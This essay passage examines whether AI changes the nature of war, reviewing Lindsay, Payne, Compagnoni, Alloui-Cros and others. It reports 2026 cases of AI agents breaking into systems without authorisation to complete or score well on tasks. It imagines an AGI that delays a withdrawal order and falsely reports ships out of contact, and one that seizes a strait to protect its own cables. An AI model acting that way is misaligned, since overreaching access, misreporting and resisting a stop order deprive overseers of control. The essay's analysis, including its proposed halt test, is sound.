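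War complicates even this task. If drones are watching the road, a breakdown may kill the crew. An officer who counts that breakdown as ten times as bad will want to replace every pump with more than a 1 per cent chance of failing. The depot may then run out of pumps, and someone will have to decide which units go without.

Suppose the attacker would lose 300 lives in an immediate assault on the surrounded town. If it waited a week, it would lose 50, and the garrison might surrender. If the garrison did not surrender, the attacker would lose another 400 in the assault. The software estimates the chance of surrender at 60 per cent. The attacker would therefore lose 210 lives on average by waiting (50 + 0.4 × 400), and waiting is the better choice as long as the chance of surrender is above 37.5 per cent.

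The calculation is correct, but the software's 60 per cent may mean very little because it rests on a few old sieges and on intercepted messages about hunger, which the garrison could have faked. The formula also counts only the attacker's soldiers. It leaves out the townspeople and the peace talks that begin on Friday, which would go better with the town already taken. Whoever chooses what the formula includes makes most of the decision, even if the software does all the arithmetic.

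Lindsay allows that one of the eight conditions is often easy to meet in war because commanders accept many errors. A campaign can continue when some bombs miss, for example. But commanders accept fewer errors in a hostage rescue or with nuclear weapons.

### Why war is a hard place for AI

Lindsay attributes this pattern to institutions. A company that uses AI to plan taxi routes relies on standard maps, enforceable contracts, courts and customers who mostly want the same thing. These provide good data and settle what the software should aim for. War tends to break out where such arrangements are weak, and an enemy has strong reason to disrupt those that remain. So the conditions that help AI are scarcest in the situations where armies most want to use it to fight.

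He therefore expects military AI to work best in the parts of an army that most resemble civilian life, such as supply, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. He also expects armies that rely on it to need more skilled people to repair the systems, find data and argue about what to predict.

One of his examples is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automatic shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its advisory panel because he thought nobody could make the software reliable. Programmers normally make military software reliable by fixing it while it is in use. Parnas described helicopters taking programmers out to Navy ships, and debugging notes still on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for repairs, and nobody could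 test the system realistically beforehand.

Lindsay thinks enemies will respond by attacking the data, or by moving the fight somewhere the machines haven't been trained for. Robots may also hide how much a government cares about winning, which wars used to reveal when an army kept losing soldiers and fought on. If an army loses only robots, the enemy may try to find out by attacking civilians, spreading the war or making it last longer. In that case machines would have reduced uncertainty about where the tanks are but increased uncertainty about how much the other side will endure.

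The war with Iran is mixed evidence for Lindsay's argument. American forces used AI for targeting, which is much closer to combat than supply work. But buildings on a list prepared months ahead are more like fuel pumps than a surrounded town, since they don't move and analysts can study them in peacetime. And outdated records led to the attack on the school in Minab, which is the kind of failure we would expect if he is right.

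His claim that judgment remains human has held up less well. A language model will rank two outcomes if an officer asks which is better. The ranking depends on the model's training and instructions, so it reflects other people's judgment, and she probably doesn't know whose. If she accepts it, she has let someone else decide what matters, which is a judgment and not a prediction.

### The case against an AI general

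Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen go further than Lindsay. In *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023), they argue that machine learning is unsuited to command at any level, and that more data and computing power will not change this. In their view, machine learning relies on *induction*, while command in war requires *abduction*. Induction draws a general rule from many cases, as when someone who has seen a thousand white swans expects the next to be white. Abduction looks for the best explanation of a particular, perhaps unique, set of facts, as a detective does.

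Suppose the enemy's artillery, which has fired every night for a month, stops. The enemy may be short of shells, moving its guns, observing a secret ceasefire or preparing a surprise. Statistics from other wars might show that artillery usually stops because of shortages. But a good commander looks for an explanation of this particular silence that also fits the trucks a scout saw yesterday and the enemy general's fondness for tricks.

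The argument is strong against software that only extends past patterns, as most military AI in use in 2023 did, but weaker against machine learning in general. Language models can list explanations for the silent guns and suggest what evidence would distinguish them, and by late 2026 the best AI systems could work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. This looks like at least a modest form of abduction, even if the training behind it was inductive. People's ability to reason abductively also comes partly from experience.

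Success in games is still poor evidence that a machine could command in war. *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (Alloui-Cros, 2022) cites Meta's program Cicero, which did very well at Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiation. But every Diplomacy player knows the rules, the map and what counts as winning. In war the goal itself can change, as when a commander outside a surrounded town learns that her government no longer wants it.

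Strachan considers what would happen if the sceptics were wrong and a machine made better decisions than any general. Keeping a person in command could then make decisions slower and worse. He asks how the commander would feel about overruling the machine. If she overrules it and loses, everyone will know she ignored better advice. She may therefore follow it even when she is right to doubt it, and be left with only formal control.

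### Whether AI is only a tool

*Military Strategy Magazine* published the most direct exchange about machine strategists and the nature of war. Baptiste Alloui-Cros argued in 2022 that AI does not change the nature of war. In the next issue, *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (Compagnoni, 2023) accepted this for existing AI but not for an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Compagnoni was interested in an AGI that was also conscious and far more intelligent than people.

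Alloui-Cros's main premise is that AI is a tool. He quotes the computing pioneer Ted Nelson, who said that both the good and the bad news about computers is that "they do what you tell them to do". A program that follows rigid rules is predictable, so an enemy who works out the rules can exploit them, but a more flexible program makes more mistakes. Alloui-Cros argues that this trade-off limits what AI can do in war and keeps people on the battlefield.

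Compagnoni replies that a conscious AGI, unlike a tool, might have purposes of its own. They disagree partly about timing, since Alloui-Cros was mostly writing about systems that did one task well.

AI systems in late 2026 fit neither description neatly. General models now do many single tasks better than the specialised programs they replaced, so flexibility does not always reduce accuracy. Developers also train these models on examples instead of writing out their rules, so it is less clear what anyone has "told" them. In 2026 AI companies disclosed that some of their agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into computer systems without authorisation. The agents seem to have been trying to complete the tasks their developers had set, or to score well on them, by unapproved means.

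Those incidents count against the premise that AI does what people tell it to, but they don't show that it has purposes of its own. An AI can disobey instructions while still pursuing a goal that people gave it. The incidents also happened in computer networks, so they aren't evidence of how a weapon would behave, though they are a reason to test one carefully.

Alloui-Cros's next premise is that people stay in control as long as they can accept or reject a machine's suggestions. He thinks AI, used well, would sharpen a strategist's coup d'oeil. Grandmasters have learned ideas from the chess program AlphaZero that human players had missed for centuries. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with computers beat grandmasters who also had computers, apparently because the amateurs worked better with the machines. But chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little, so the example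 is less reassuring than it was.

Compagnoni answers, much as the speed argument does, that human control could become a handicap against machines that attack without pause. A government can program limits beforehand, but policy then has a smaller role once the fighting starts. He sees this danger when people use a super-intelligent but non-conscious machine as a weapon, because he assumes that a conscious one would control its own escalation. That assumption is doubtful, since people are conscious and often escalate by mistake.

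Alloui-Cros also appeals to passion, arguing that war starts and ends in the heart and that AI can't calculate the will to resist. Compagnoni partly agrees, and thinks passion might be the only part of the trinity to survive. He suggests that a machine that placed extreme value on its own existence could treat any human activity as a threat and live in permanent "AI-fear". This is speculation about a machine that doesn't exist, and he admits that nobody knows whether it would have any motives.

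Compagnoni's strongest claim about chance is that a machine would approach "Laplace's demon" as its intelligence grew. This imaginary being knows the position of everything and can therefore calculate the future. Two such commanders could work out who would win without fighting the battle, which would be Clausewitz's war by algebra. Compagnoni cites Watts and concedes that perfect knowledge is impossible in practice, but thinks an AGI would still have almost no friction compared with a person.

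A simple game shows what this leaves out. An attacker can cross a river by the north bridge or the south bridge, and the defender has enough troops to hold only one. The attacker succeeds if he picks the undefended bridge. If he favours either bridge, a clever defender will notice and hold that one, so the attacker's best plan is to toss a coin. The defender should do the same, and the attack then succeeds half the time.

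More intelligence doesn't help either side. A defender who knew everything about the river, the weather and both armies would still have only an even chance, unless she could see the coin. She might do so by stealing the attacker's software, but he could guard against this by using a random number to choose at the last moment. Two super-intelligent commanders would make fewer factual mistakes but would have good reason to stay unpredictable to each other. Chance would therefore still matter between equals, though an AGI fighting ordinary people might face very little of it.

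Compagnoni concludes that one or two parts of the trinity might collapse, and he gives two answers to the question in his title. Fighting among AGIs would not change the nature of war, because it would be a new kind of interaction with its own nature. But wars among people who use an AGI could change in nature. The first answer follows the definition standard and the second follows the removal standard. He does not explain why losing an element would make fighting among AGIs something other than war, but leave fighting among people a war with a new nature.

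### Strategists that did not evolve

In *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018) and *I, Warbot* (2021), Kenneth Payne argues that every strategist so far has had a mind shaped by evolution, and that a machine strategist would be the first without that history. His case for change does not depend on the machine being conscious. Our ancestors lived in small groups that competed with other groups. They became good at guessing what others were thinking, and they cared about status, loyalty and revenge. A general who senses that a rival is bluffing is using these old abilities. Nuclear weapons made the consequences of mistakes far worse, but the same kind of mind still decided whether to use them.

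In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, Payne distinguished two senses of war's nature. The first is that war is violence between groups of people, full of emotion and chance, and he did not expect AI to change that for a long time. The second is that people have always made the decisions in war. He thought AI would change this, starting with small tactical choices that gradually "pile up into something more significant". For example, a machine that can choose which aircraft attacks might later choose when to send in the reserves.

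Payne did not expect machines to take over strategy in his lifetime. Strategy depends on questions such as what the enemy intends, how hard they will fight and what one's own side wants, and he thought AI was bad at answering them. Lindsay quotes Payne's summary from *I, Warbot*, that such machines will be "incredible combatants, but limited strategists". Payne said there has to be a "firebreak" between the battle and the strategy where people come in, but he admitted it was not clear where.

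That limit looks less firm now than in 2021, partly because of Payne's own crisis simulations of 2026, in which language models led imaginary nuclear powers. Language models are also less alien than the machine strategists he had in mind. Unlike AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself, a language model learns from what people have written, including their histories of pride, fear and revenge. It may therefore reproduce much of the psychology that Payne expected machines to lack, even though it lacks the body that gave people reasons to be afraid.

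Payne's second sense of "nature" faces the same objection as the argument from speed, that human decision is not one of Clausewitz's elements of war. But it does better by the degree standard. Suppose a government threatens to bomb a rival's power stations, expecting the rival's leaders to take fright and look for a way out. If those leaders follow software that considers only the chance of keeping a province, the threat may have no effect. Deterrence depends on knowing what the other side fears, and leaders who assume they face a human mind could misjudge a whole war.

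Strachan is more cautious than Payne. He thinks new technology has usually changed war gradually, because armies have to mix new weapons with old ones and enemies adapt. But he names three things that could bring a revolution: the actual use of nuclear weapons, software that coordinates forces on land, at sea, in the air and in space within minutes or seconds, and AGI. Advocates of AGI expect it to transform the conduct of war by the end of the 2020s. They believe that only the United States and China will master it, and that no other country will then be able to stand against them.

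This would be a revolution in who can fight whom, but Strachan doesn't claim that it would change war's nature. He thinks war's nature depends on violence, and he expects all three developments to make combat more violent as long as people still do the fighting. If nobody killed or wounded anyone, he writes, war's nature would change, and "it would become something else". He treats a change in war's nature and war becoming something else as the same thing, although the first follows the removal standard and the second the definition standard.

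### Skill and purpose

Much of this debate does not distinguish between a machine that is better at strategy than people and a machine that has goals of its own. Suppose a government tells an AGI to reopen a strait that a rival has closed.

In one version of the story, the AGI produces a plan that no admiral would have thought of. The cabinet approves it, receives honest reports and can stop the operation at any time. The AGI now does the work that required a commander's talent, and perhaps makes most of the choices about how to fight. But the cabinet still sets the purpose, the rival still resists, and nobody is certain of the outcome. By the removal standard, the nature of war has not changed.

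In another version, the cabinet decides after a week that it would rather negotiate. The AGI treats this as one more obstacle to opening the strait, so it delays the order to withdraw and reports that the ships are out of contact. It has no goal beyond the one the cabinet gave it, but the cabinet no longer controls when the war stops. The agents that exceeded their limits in 2026 behaved a little like this, but did much less harm.

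Compagnoni would probably not call the rest of the fighting a war, since he writes that violence by an AI that has gone "rogue" without a freely chosen purpose is "an unnatural disaster". The rival's government might disagree. Its sailors are still fighting for a political aim against an enemy that is trying to defeat them, even if only the remains of a policy are left on the enemy's side. The fighting would be much like the Battle of New Orleans, which took place before news of the peace treaty arrived, except that no messenger could end it.

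Suppose the AGI does have a purpose of its own, and seizes the strait to protect the undersea cables it runs on. This would be the most alarming case, but it fits Clausewitz's picture of a duel better than the runaway operation does, because two opponents would be using force to impose their wills, each for a reason. Whether the AGI's reason counted as political would depend on how broadly one defines "political". There is no good evidence that any current system has purposes of this kind.

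A government that worries only about machines with their own desires may therefore miss the more likely danger. Highly capable strategy software with no desires could still take the decision to stop fighting away from people, and a record of victories would not reveal the problem. A navy could test for it in exercises by ordering the software to halt just when it predicts a victory.
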